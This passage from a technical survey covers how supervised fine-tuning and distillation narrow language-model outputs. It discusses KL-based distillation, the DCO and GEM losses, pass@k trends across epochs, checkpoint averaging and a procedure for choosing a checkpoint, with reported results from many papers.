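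Their remedy keeps reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL only where the teacher's entropy exceeds a threshold. On six mathematics benchmarks, it raised pass@8 by 1.4 points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.4 points for one with 1.7 billion and 5.1 points for one with 4 billion. Average single-attempt accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points. For the two larger students, pass@8 rose more than single-attempt accuracy, which suggests that extra attempts had become more useful.

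#### Better at the first attempt, behind the teacher at sixteen

In *Influence-Directed Distillation*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared students with their teachers at one and sixteen attempts. In one setting, the student was Qwen3-4B and the teacher was a version of it trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@16, in percent.

| Competition | Student before | Teacher | Student after standard on-policy distillation | Student after the adjusted method |
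|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.7 / 56.7 | 53.3 / 80.0 | 54.6 / 78.7 | 56.7 / 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.5 / 56.7 | 53.5 / 73.3 | 51.8 / 65.7 | 53.3 / 70.0 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 23.1 / 39.0 | 26.7 / 53.5 | 26.5 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 60.0 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 11.2 / 36.7 | 35.4 / 63.3 | 31.2 / 58.3 | 32.3 / 60.1 |

After standard distillation, the student's pass@1 was close to the teacher's on most tests, but its pass@16 was lower on all four. The same was true of an 8-billion-parameter student. AIME 2024 is the clearest case because both students had slightly higher pass@1 than their teachers but still had lower pass@16, so lower accuracy cannot explain the difference.

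The student learned the teacher's accuracy more fully than its range, but the gaps are modest. The largest, 7.6 points on AIME 2025, equals about two of the test's 30 problems. The student's pass@16 also rose well above its starting level on every test, so by this measure it did not narrow relative to its earlier version.

Yang and colleagues found that most of the entropy loss came from tokens on which the two models already almost agreed. The update on each of these tokens has a tiny effect, but there are a great many of them. As in SFT, whether an update raises or lowers entropy depends partly on how likely the token already was.

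The adjusted method in the table leaves every update that raises entropy unchanged. It multiplies the rest by |p − q| / (p + q), which is close to zero when the models agree and close to one when they strongly disagree. The only information it needs from the teacher is the teacher's probability for the sampled token. Pass@16 improved on all four tests and exceeded the teacher's on two, while pass@1 changed little.

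#### When more entropy means a failing student

Forward KL can be the riskier choice in on-policy training. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter student collapsed during on-policy training with forward KL, while reverse KL kept its entropy stable and gave the best accuracy. According to the paper, forward KL forces a small student to cover everything the teacher might write, starting from the student's own flawed text, which pushes it into text that neither model handles well. Zucchet and Linderman got a different result with an even smaller student on easier problems, so the outcome probably depends on the task and answer length.

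*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) describes how such a failure can go unnoticed. Early in a run on medical questions, the forward KL became small, which normally means that the student has learned to match the teacher. But both models' entropy was close to 12 nats, equivalent to choosing at random among about 163,000 tokens. The student's text had become so incoherent that the teacher could not predict the next token either, and the two models' predictions matched only because both were close to random. Anyone who uses forward KL to protect variety should also monitor entropy and accuracy.

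#### A student much narrower than its teacher

A student can become less varied than its teacher. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images to follow a written set of safety principles. The teacher was a version of the student's starting model with the principles in its prompt. The principles alone made the teacher's answers shorter, less varied and more likely to be refusals. Training with reverse KL then exaggerated these tendencies in the student. An AI judge found the student more helpful than the starting model in only 25% of comparisons.

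To improve the teacher, Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned it on a mixture of safe answers and answers in the model's original style. Two epochs worked well. After five epochs, the teacher still had fairly high entropy and wrote long answers, but its student's diversity collapsed, as measured by Self-BLEU over 16 answers to each of 50 questions. The student's safety win rate against the starting model also fell, from 78% with the two-epoch teacher to 56% with the five-epoch teacher.

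They attribute the collapse to overfitting in the teacher. The teacher's entropy did not predict the collapse, perhaps because entropy can stay high when a model varies only the phrasing of its answer. A developer should therefore distil a small trial student before committing to a teacher, and sample from it repeatedly on prompts where people's answers differ.

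## Choosing how long to train and which checkpoint to keep

Training for more epochs usually raises a model's accuracy on the first attempt, so developers who compare checkpoints by accuracy tend to keep a late one. In some experiments, the late checkpoint solved fewer problems than an earlier one when each was allowed many attempts per problem. The drop was steep for models that answered mathematics problems without showing reasoning, and small or absent in several experiments where models wrote out their reasoning.

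### More epochs, fewer problems solved

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on another 500. The reference solutions contained final answers without reasoning.

| Epochs | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
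| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Over four epochs, pass@1 rose by 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 20. Results were similar for the larger Llama-3-70B, whose pass@256 fell from 68.8% to 44.2%.

This cannot happen on a single problem, but the average over many problems can fall if training makes right answers more likely on some and less likely on others. Chen and colleagues give an example with two problems. One model always gives the same answer to each problem and is right on one of them, so it scores 50% however many attempts it makes. Another model has a 10% probability of giving the right answer to each problem. It scores 10% with one attempt, passes 50% at seven attempts, and approaches 100% with more.

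Chen and colleagues measured the probability that the fine-tuned Llama gave to its greedy answer, the one it produces by always choosing the most likely token. On the test problems, this probability grew over training, and by the end only a small share of the highly confident answers were right. When such an answer is wrong, extra samples mostly repeat the same mistake, as the theory of overconfidence predicts.

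But pass@256 without reasoning partly measures guessing. Chen and colleagues also tested the model on the 2024 AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right answer within 256 attempts 23% of the time. The model scored 30.5% after one epoch and 15.2% after four. The drop came at least partly from the model guessing a narrower range of answers, and a wide range of guesses is less valuable than several ways to solve a problem.

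The drop nearly disappeared when the references included worked solutions. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five, a drop about the size of the measurement error. The model's confidence in its most common answer also grew much less.

Training on easy problems stopped helping late in the first epoch. At two points in that epoch, Chen and colleagues calculated how a training step on unseen problems of each difficulty level would affect pass@256 on the test set. Early on, every level helped. Near the end, the second-easiest level no longer helped and the easiest lowered pass@256. The model was already more confident on easy problems, so it had less to learn from them.

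### Direct Coverage Optimization

The best level of confidence depends on how many attempts the model will get. Suppose a model's top answer is right on 60% of problems and its second answer is right on the other 40%. With one attempt, it should always give its top answer. With two, it should give the top answer 60% of the time, and with ten, 51%.

Direct Coverage Optimization (DCO), the loss that Chen and colleagues propose, builds the number of attempts into training. If p is the model's probability for the whole reference answer, the loss is

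L = −log[1 − (1 − p)^N],

which is minus the log of the chance that the reference appears at least once in N samples. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

F = N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / [1 − (1 − p)^N].

When N is 1, F is always 1 and DCO is ordinary cross-entropy. When N is 256, F is about 0.58 for a reference answer with a probability of 1/256, 0.21 for one with a probability of 1%, and 0.03 for one with a probability of 2%. Training therefore almost stops raising an answer's probability once that probability is well above 1/N. Easy examples reach that point first, and Chen and colleagues replaced examples that had a low F with new ones.

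In the tests with bare answers, models did best at a given number of attempts when they had been trained with a similar N. Models trained for many attempts did worse when they got only a few. With worked solutions, DCO after five epochs had a higher pass@64 than cross-entropy (64.3% compared with 60.9%) but a lower pass@1 (7.8% compared with 9.9%). The version of DCO for worked solutions has to estimate p by sampling 64 solutions to each training problem, which takes roughly ten times as much computation as the training step.

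The researchers also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write formal proofs, applying DCO to each proof step. On MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, the best DCO setting proved 39.5% of theorems in about 4,000 attempts, compared with 37.4% for cross-entropy. Pooling the attempts of five models trained with different values of N raised this to 43.6%, while the cross-entropy model reached 39.5% with five times as many attempts. Five cross-entropy models from separate training runs might also have beaten one, but the paper does not include that comparison.

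DCO in its basic form would have almost no effect when training on stories. The probability of any particular 500-token story is already far below 1/N, so F stays close to 1 and the loss behaves like cross-entropy. DCO also doesn't control where the remaining probability goes, so it can leave room for other good answers without teaching the model to produce them.

### Convergence on one line of reasoning

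Dang and colleagues measured more directly whether a model is losing different ways of reaching the right answer, which Chen and colleagues' pass@k figures do not show. Dang's team fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems with worked solutions. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier.

They then sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem from successive Gemma checkpoints. The shares of distinct final answers and distinct sequences of arithmetic operations both fell, and the solutions became more alike in meaning. By the end, most of the probability for a given problem was on a single line of reasoning. The model was not just making fewer mistakes, since the sequences of operations also converged.

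Reinforcement learning did not restore the variety. When Dang and colleagues used it to continue training several Qwen checkpoints, pass@1 rose, but pass@k at larger k could still fall. They also analysed a simplified model that chooses among several equally good answers and one bad one. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, training ends with all the probability on one good answer, because whichever answer is rewarded becomes more likely to be sampled and rewarded again. Adding the penalty preserves the good answers' original proportions if one common algorithm converges. A model that starts with 60% on one method, 20% on another and 20% on errors would still use the first method three times as often as the second. Real training can give different results, since reinforcement learning slightly widened the range of Olmo 3 Think's answers.

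### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

Dang and colleagues' remedy is to average the weights of two checkpoints from the same run:

w = ½ × w_early + ½ × w_late.

The early checkpoint comes from the end of the first epoch. The method adapts WiSE-FT, an earlier technique that averages a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version. The result is a single model, so it takes no more compute to run than either checkpoint.

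For both small models, some mixture of the two checkpoints had a higher pass@1 than the late one and a higher pass@k than the early one. Equal weights generally worked well. On MATH500, when a reward model or a majority vote chose among the answers, the averaged Gemma model did 5% to 7% better than the final checkpoint. Reinforcement learning runs that started from the averaged model also reached a higher pass@1 with less data than runs that started from the final or an early checkpoint.

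Early stopping and a higher temperature both trade accuracy for variety. For two attempts, the trade-off has an exact form,

average pass@2 = 1 − (m² + v),

where m is the average error rate and v is the variance of the error rate between problems. Longer SFT lowers m but raises v, because the model becomes nearly always right on some problems and nearly always wrong on others. Stopping early keeps v low but leaves m high. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered v in the late Gemma checkpoint, but made its answers less accurate. Averaging the weights lowered both. At no temperature from 0.7 to 1.6 did an ordinary Gemma checkpoint match the final averaged model's pass@k.

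Raising the temperature is still worth trying first because it requires no training and is easy to reverse. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports a similar limit on three coding benchmarks, where raising the temperature recovered only part of the coverage that further training could add, and eventually lowered pass@100.

Drawing more samples and discarding duplicates could also help, if the developer can compare final answers automatically. For a small model on GSM8K, Dang and colleagues found that no standard sampling method raised pass@4 above about 67%, but that it would have been 83% if the four attempts had been the model's four most likely distinct answers. The model could still produce many of the missing right answers, but repeated answers used up the attempts.

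Other ways of combining weights may work on models that have finished training. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores selected layers of a post-trained model and reports more varied outputs without using more compute per answer.

### Evidence that pass@k need not fall

Dang and colleagues found a weaker effect when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a broad set of mathematics, science and coding questions with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The share of distinct answers on the 2024 AIME declined during training, but pass@16 and pass@32 improved more slowly instead of falling, while pass@1 rose steadily. Averaging the final checkpoint with the one from epoch 3 still improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

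Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, checked an earlier report of this collapse by Dang's team and found no consistent drop in pass@k. They compared four finished models with their starting models at 1, 5 and 10 attempts. Three were made by applying reinforcement learning to a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, so only the fourth, S1.1-7B, shows the effect of SFT. It improved at every k. On the 2024 AIME, its pass@1 rose by 5.7 points and its pass@10 by 13.5.

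That result is a counterexample to the idea that SFT always lowers pass@k. It doesn't show whether S1.1-7B narrowed during training, because Hochlehnert and colleagues did not test its intermediate checkpoints. S1.1-7B also started from an assistant model rather than a base model, and ten attempts may be too few to reveal the losses that Chen and colleagues saw most clearly at 256 attempts.

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that pass@k fell after reinforcement learning only where pass@1 also fell, but their results are more mixed. For II-Thought on the 2024 AIME, pass@1 rose by 2.5 points while pass@10 fell by 3.6, and DeepScaleR shows a similar pattern on another competition. These differences could be noise, since the two tests have only 30 and 40 problems. The same paper found that pass@1 on such small tests could vary by 5 to 15 points when only the random seed changed.

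These experiments suggest that pass@k falls most when a model trains for many epochs on a narrow task, especially with short references that it can memorise. When the data are broad, new reasoning skills can outweigh the loss of variety. On OpenThoughts, for example, pass@k kept rising while answers became less varied.

### Choosing a checkpoint for reinforcement learning

The checkpoint with the highest accuracy after SFT is often a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics. Training for eight epochs instead of two on the same data gave better scores after SFT but visibly worse scores after reinforcement learning. A single epoch was not best either. In most of their experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of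 them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

They also looked for measurements that predict the final result. The table gives rank correlations for models trained on one dataset for different lengths of time and with different numbers of examples. A value of 1 would mean the measurement ranked the models in exactly the same order as their final results.

| Measured after SFT | Llama3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
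|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Loss on held-out references | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Held-out loss and pass@64 were better guides than pass@1. Held-out loss can't be used to rank models trained on different datasets, because each model's loss is measured against a different kind of reference. Pass@64 still worked well for comparing those models, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98.

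Pass@64 is not always enough to choose a checkpoint. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned two base models on 5,000 programming problems with written reasoning, then gave several checkpoints the same reinforcement learning. All the Qwen model's checkpoints had pass@64 between 90% and 93% before reinforcement learning, but their results afterward were very different.

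| Epochs of SFT | Qwen 3B: pass@1 before | Qwen 3B: best pass@10 during | DeepSeek 6.7B: pass@1 before | DeepSeek 6.7B: best pass@10 during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 38.3% | 89.1% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 41.3% | 88.1% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 41.3% | 88.8% |

The most accurate Qwen checkpoint was the worst starting point for reinforcement learning, while the length of SFT made little difference for DeepSeek. Aphale and Liu explain this by how their reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, works. It samples eight answers to a problem and compares their rewards, so the model learns nothing from the problem when all eight are right or all eight are wrong. If each answer has probability p of being right, this happens with probability (1 − p)⁸ + p⁸, which is under 2% when p is 0.4 but 85% when p is 0.02, the level to which the longest-trained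 Qwen model fell during reinforcement learning.

This explains why that model failed to recover, but not why its accuracy first fell. It began with the highest pass@1 of the Qwen checkpoints, so by this formula it should have had the most to learn from. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a separate test of the models after reinforcement learning, with 128 samples per problem, pass@10 was 60% for the one-epoch Qwen checkpoint, peaked at 64% for the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, and was 55% for the longest-trained one.

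Aphale and Liu suggest using entropy to flag risky checkpoints. Qwen's entropy fell from 0.23 nats after one epoch to 0.12 after 5.8, and lower entropy generally went with worse results. But they measured entropy only at the first token of each answer, and the 3.8-epoch checkpoint did worse than the 1.9-epoch one despite having slightly higher entropy. They based their threshold of 0.18 nats on the Qwen results. The same threshold flagged none of the four DeepSeek checkpoints, which was correct, but whether it works for other models is still unknown.

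Most smaller reports have similar findings. *SignalReasoner* (2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model for wireless engineering problems, got noticeably lower accuracy when reinforcement learning started from the final SFT checkpoint, so it used an intermediate one. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found instead that fitting the SFT data more closely helped later reinforcement learning until the training loss fell below about 0.05, after which the benefit levelled off but did not reverse. For a model that has not yet learned the basic skills, the benefit of further SFT probably outweighs the loss of variety.

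### A procedure for selecting a checkpoint

A developer who relied on held-out loss alone would often stop training too soon. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), which trained agents to answer questions, the loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but accuracy was always highest at the third epoch or later. Small differences in accuracy are also a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep. Across 60 runs on mathematics, *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found no clear gain from choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy over keeping the last one. A developer can therefore treat checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy as tied and prefer the one with more varied outputs.

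The following procedure combines the evidence above, though no study has tested it as a whole.

1. **Decide how people will use the model.** The choice depends on whether it will give one answer, give many answers that a program checks, write open-ended text or go on to reinforcement learning.
2. **Save checkpoints early and often.** Half an epoch, one epoch and every epoch after that is a reasonable schedule. Keep the first-epoch checkpoint for averaging.
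3. **Measure the base model and every checkpoint in the same way.** Use several hundred checkable problems for pass@1 and pass@k, held-out references for the loss, and open-ended prompts for quality and per-prompt diversity.
4. **Add averaged models to the candidates.** Average the first-epoch checkpoint with each late one at equal weights, and measure the results like any other checkpoint.
5. **Try several temperatures for each candidate.** Otherwise, a checkpoint may lose only because the default temperature doesn't suit it.
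6. **Choose by the intended use.** For single answers, take the most accurate candidate. For many checked answers, take the one with the highest pass@k at the k that users will have. For open-ended text, take the most varied candidate above a minimum quality.
7. **Repeat the comparison on new prompts.** Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs with different seeds on small tests.

To choose a checkpoint for reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues suggest first dropping any candidate that has both lower accuracy and higher held-out loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@64. If those scores are close, as in the Qwen experiment, short trial runs from two or three of the remaining candidates are safer than relying on entropy.

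To estimate pass@k, it is best to draw n samples per problem, with n larger than k, count the c correct ones and average

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With 2 correct answers in 20 samples, for example, the estimate of pass@10 is 76%. This uses every sample and is much less noisy than drawing only ten.

Comparing the first checkpoints with the base model also shows whether the length of training is the main problem. Chen's and Dang's teams tracked changes after SFT had begun, but most of the models that Klypa and Cherednichenko trained on Alpaca had narrowed substantially within one epoch. If the half-epoch checkpoint is already about as narrow as the last one, stopping earlier will restore little variety, and the developer should look for more varied references.

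## The GEM loss: matching the data while keeping entropy

Early stopping limits how far cross-entropy concentrates probability, but it can also end training before the model has learned the task. Li and colleagues instead change the loss. They object that cross-entropy takes probability from every other token at each update and never stops moving it to the reference token. Their method, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization), takes almost no probability from tokens that are already unlikely, and it slows the transfer sharply once the reference token has become the most likely one. GEM requires about as much compute as cross-entropy.

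### How the loss works

At each position in a reference response, the model gives every token j a probability pⱼ. GEM computes a second distribution, q, by raising these probabilities to the power 1/β and rescaling them to sum to one:

qⱼ = pⱼ^(1/β) / Σ pₖ^(1/β), with β between 0 and 1.

This auxiliary distribution is a sharpened copy of the model's own, the same one that a sampler would use at a temperature of β. If token i is the reference, the loss is

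L = −ln pᵢ + Σ qⱼ ln pⱼ.

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is a penalty that grows as the model gives more probability to the tokens it already favours. Training recomputes q at every step but treats it as a constant when calculating the gradient.

The cross-entropy gradient for token j's logit is pⱼ, minus 1 if j is the reference token. The second term adds qⱼ − pⱼ, which replaces pⱼ with qⱼ and leaves the rest of the gradient unchanged.

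The "game" in the name has two players. One chooses q to maximise Σ qⱼ ln pⱼ + βH(q), where H is entropy, and the formula for q is the solution. The other is the model, which adjusts p to favour the reference over tokens drawn from q. Because the vocabulary is finite, a computer can calculate q exactly, without training a second network or drawing samples.

In the earlier example, four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the reference. If β is 0.5, squaring the probabilities and rescaling gives a q of 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. The table shows how a step of size 1 changes each logit.

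| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (reference) | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Change under cross-entropy | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.80 | −0.10 |
| Change under GEM | −0.53 | −0.30 | +0.87 | −0.03 |

GEM spares the rare token, but it lowers the probability of the most likely alternative more than cross-entropy would. This can be undesirable. If the reference is "coffee" and token 1 is "tea", the first step takes more probability from a good answer. It also raises the reference's probability slightly more, to 46% instead of 43%.

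Most of GEM's benefit comes once the reference is ahead. If the reference has a probability of 90% and a single alternative has the other 10%, cross-entropy still raises the reference's logit by 0.10 per step, while GEM raises it by only 0.01. The next table shows the effect of repeating the update ten times.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (reference) | Token 4 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
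| Before training | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.85 |
| Cross-entropy, 10 steps | 3% | 3% | 92% | 2% | 0.52 |
| GEM, 10 steps | 9% | 9% | 76% | 5% | 1.17 |

GEM would need more than a hundred steps to raise the reference token's probability to 92%. β controls the strength of this slowdown. At β = 1, q equals p and GEM is cross-entropy. As β approaches 0, q puts all its weight on the model's top token, so training on an example stops as soon as the reference is that token.

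### The distribution GEM aims for

With many answers to the same prompt, training settles when the average update to every logit is zero. Under cross-entropy, this happens when p matches the data. Under GEM, it happens when q does, and because q is a sharpened copy of p, the model itself ends up flatter than the data:

p is proportional to (data distribution)^β.

Suppose 90% of the references give answer A and 10% give answer B. Raising these shares to the power β = 0.7 gives 0.929 and 0.200, which rescale to about 82% and 18%. Li and colleagues connect this result to minimising the reverse KL from the model to the data with an entropy bonus, KL(p‖data) − γH(p). Minimising this objective gives the same distribution when γ = 1/β − 1, or about 0.43 here.

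GEM's target is therefore more varied than the training data by design, which can partly offset a narrow teacher. If an aligned teacher gives answer B 5% of the time, a student at this equilibrium would give it about 11% of the time.

The same flattening makes mistakes more frequent. If 1% of the references contain a wrong digit at some step of a calculation, the student would write a wrong digit there almost 4% of the time. GEM is also a poor choice for imitating a population. Two people from the 90/10 group would agree 82% of the time, but two samples from the model would agree only 71% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of β recovers the proportions in the data exactly.

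### When each prompt has one reference

The guarantee that GEM keeps entropy assumes the data give every answer some probability. A dataset with one reference answer per prompt gives that answer probability 1 and every other answer probability 0. Zero raised to the power β is still zero, so the formula gives the same final distribution as cross-entropy, with all the probability on the reference. Similar prompts can supply some of the missing alternatives, but only until the model learns to distinguish the prompts.

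Klypa and Cherednichenko make the limitation clearer by proving that GEM has the same gradient as the loss

−β ln qᵢ,

which is cross-entropy on the sharpened distribution, multiplied by β. This also makes GEM very easy to implement. A developer divides the logits by β, computes the standard loss and multiplies it by β. When the model generates text, it uses the original logits.

GEM fits q to the data and then samples from a flatter version of q. At full convergence, this would be equivalent to training with cross-entropy and sampling at temperature 1/β. For a prompt with one reference answer, that temperature would have no effect, because flattening doesn't change a distribution that has all its probability on one answer.

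GEM's benefit on ordinary SFT data therefore depends on stopping before convergence. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that SFT does stop before then in practice, because it makes a limited number of noisy updates. Whether a particular run does so depends on its length. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares checkpoints from ordinary SFT on mathematics. A moderately trained checkpoint had a training loss of 0.111 and a token entropy of 0.184, while an overtrained one had a loss of 0.002 and an entropy of 0.024. The overtrained checkpoint was slightly more accurate on the first attempt (15.8% against 15.2%) but gained less from extra attempts.

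Those losses correspond to typical reference-token probabilities of about 89% and 99.8%. Suppose GEM brought q to the same two probabilities, with only one alternative to the reference token at each position. At β = 0.7, the alternative's probability in the model's actual outputs would be 18% instead of 10.5% in the first case, and 1.3% instead of 0.2% in the second. GEM would preserve a useful amount of variety in the moderate run but very little in the long one, so a developer who switches to it still has to choose the number of epochs carefully.

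### How GEM differs from raising the temperature afterwards

Within a single context, GEM can give almost the same probabilities as cross-entropy training followed by sampling at a higher temperature. In the four-token example, sampling at a temperature of 1.6 after ten steps of cross-entropy gives probabilities of 9%, 9%, 76% and 6%, while GEM gave 9%, 9%, 76% and 5%.

Unlike GEM, a higher temperature flattens every distribution the model produces, including those that were already right. Suppose the base model gives the correct next digit a probability of 99%, and the reference contains that digit. After ten steps of cross-entropy, a temperature of 1.6 would raise the chance of a wrong digit to nearly 5%. Under GEM, it would stay at about 1%, because the model is already confident and the update is close to zero. An unfinished GEM run can therefore preserve alternatives in contexts where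 training has changed the model a lot, without adding errors where it has changed the model little. This advantage disappears as training approaches convergence.

There is good evidence that temperature alone is a limited remedy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that changing the temperature never changes which option a model ranks first. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature cannot move probability to outputs that the model ranks low. In that study, models fine-tuned to sample from specified distributions came closer to those distributions than the untuned models did at any temperature that still produced a reasonable share of valid outputs.

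Temperature can also lose most of its effect after SFT. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) measured how varied Qwen3-8B's play was in four versions of a game. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the entropy of its move sequences by 0.727 before SFT but only 0.088 afterwards. Raising it further to 1.3 added 0.481 before SFT and 0.059 afterwards.

None of these three studies tested GEM. A fair test would compare a GEM model with a cross-entropy model sampled at several temperatures, including 1/β, and plot both variety and quality for each. If the cross-entropy model matches the GEM model's variety at the same quality, the developer can keep the standard loss and adjust the sampling temperature.

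### The original experiments

Li and colleagues tested GEM on pretrained models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They report that it matched cross-entropy on downstream tasks and produced more varied outputs, which helped when a model could make many attempts at chat and coding tasks. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on UltraFeedback.

| | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of outputs | 0.42 | 0.76 |
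| HumanEval pass@100 | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| Average drop on standard benchmarks | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

The loss is designed to produce higher entropy, so the higher entropy does not show that the extra variety was useful. The HumanEval result is better evidence because a program counts only if it passes the tests. The 7-point gain equals 11 or 12 of the benchmark's 164 problems. Like any pass@k figure, it does not show whether the model could solve each problem in more ways.

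The smaller drop on benchmarks suggests that GEM also reduced forgetting. Li and colleagues credit the extra variety, but a simpler explanation is that GEM makes smaller updates. Once the reference is much more probable than the alternatives, GEM barely changes the weights, so the model is less likely to lose what it learned in pretraining.

#### Weight decay and noisy embeddings

In the experiments, GEM also preserved more variety than two older ways of limiting overfitting, weight decay and NEFTune. Weight decay shrinks a model's weights slightly at every update. NEFTune adds random noise during training to the vectors that represent the input tokens, which makes individual examples harder to memorise.

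Both methods keep cross-entropy as the loss, so moving probability to the reference still lowers it. Weight decay can prevent complete certainty, because large logits usually need large weights, but typical settings are too weak to do much in a short run. Klypa and Cherednichenko used a weight decay of 0.01 in all their Alpaca runs. Over roughly 6,500 updates at their learning rates, the usual form of weight decay would shrink a weight by less than 1%. The outputs of their cross-entropy models still narrowed.

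When a developer trains all of a model's weights, weight decay pulls them towards zero, not towards their pretrained values, so it does not directly protect what the base model knew. Methods such as QLoRA train only small added matrices. There, weight decay shrinks the additions, which pulls the model back towards its starting point.

### Independent tests on stories and short prompts

Klypa and Cherednichenko repeated their Alpaca experiment with GEM, using the settings from the original paper. The table shows the three models that had only been pretrained. The story and short-prompt columns give Self-BLEU, and the last two give the number of distinct answers among ten on NoveltyBench.

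| Model | Stories: base | Stories: cross-entropy | Stories: GEM | Short prompts: base | Short prompts: cross-entropy | Short prompts: GEM | Distinct: cross-entropy | Distinct: GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.2 | 13.9 | 45.0 | 27.0 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 44.5 | 27.7 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 13.0 | 8.4 | 35.9 | 17.6 | 7.7 | 8.7 |

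GEM avoided 74% to 93% of the increase in overlap on stories and 53% to 67% on short prompts. Judging by the NoveltyBench counts, the models appear to have varied the content of their answers as well as the wording. The other three models also gave more varied answers with GEM than with cross-entropy on all three tests. These runs lasted only one epoch, and GEM should help most when training is short.

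The extra variety came with a small drop in quality. For the three models in the table, GEM lowered the AI judge's scores by 0.1 to 0.3 points out of 5. NoveltyBench's utility score, in which repeated answers earn no credit, rose for five of the six models after training on Alpaca but fell slightly for all six after training on UltraFeedback. Utility varied so much between prompts that neither pattern is reliable.

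These tests sampled every model at temperature 1, so they show that GEM reduces narrowing at the default setting, but not that it does better than cross-entropy at a higher temperature.

GEM's advantage in preserving knowledge also almost disappeared, which should make a developer cautious. Across the six Alpaca-trained models, average accuracy on the science questions in ARC was 70.0% with GEM and 69.7% with cross-entropy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it was 57.2% with GEM and 57.1% with cross-entropy. This does not contradict the original result, since training small added matrices for one epoch may cause little forgetting for GEM to prevent.

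GEM also made the two models with clear safety training more likely to comply with harmful requests. On a set of 100 malicious instructions, the share of unsafe replies rose from 54% with cross-entropy to 62% with GEM for Qwen-3-8B, and from 49% to 57% for Phi-4-14B. On a second set, the increases were only 1 and 3 points. When a safe model refuses a request almost every time, its unsafe replies are rare, and a loss that preserves rare replies may preserve some of these too. The paper does not test that explanation. Anyone using GEM on a model with safety training should measure refusals again afterward.

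#### Mathematics at a lower temperature

In mathematics, results from GEM models at temperature 1 varied too much from run to run for Klypa and Cherednichenko to compare methods reliably, because one wrong token can make a long solution wrong. So they lowered the temperature to 0.3 for GEM and left it at 1 for cross-entropy.

With those settings, GEM raised pass@16 for all three mathematics models on MinervaMath, a set of science-related problems, by 1 to 4 points. On GSM8K, it lowered pass@16 for all three by about 4 to 6 points but raised their average success rate by 1 to 3 points. Results on MATH500 were mixed.

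The different temperatures make this a weak test of the loss. If GEM had converged at β = 0.7, sampling at temperature 0.7 would already cancel its flattening, and sampling at 0.3 would make the outputs sharper than the training data. Low temperatures tend to raise average accuracy and lower pass@16, as happened on GSM8K. The instability at temperature 1 is still informative, because it is expected when a loss leaves more probability on alternatives at every step of a calculation.

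### GEM before reinforcement learning

Ziniu Li, GEM's first author, argues in a blog post that an SFT checkpoint with more varied outputs is a better starting point for reinforcement learning. In classic reinforcement learning, an agent starts with no knowledge of its task and has to explore, whereas a language model explores by sampling from what it learned in pretraining. Li therefore proposes using GEM for the initial fine-tuning.

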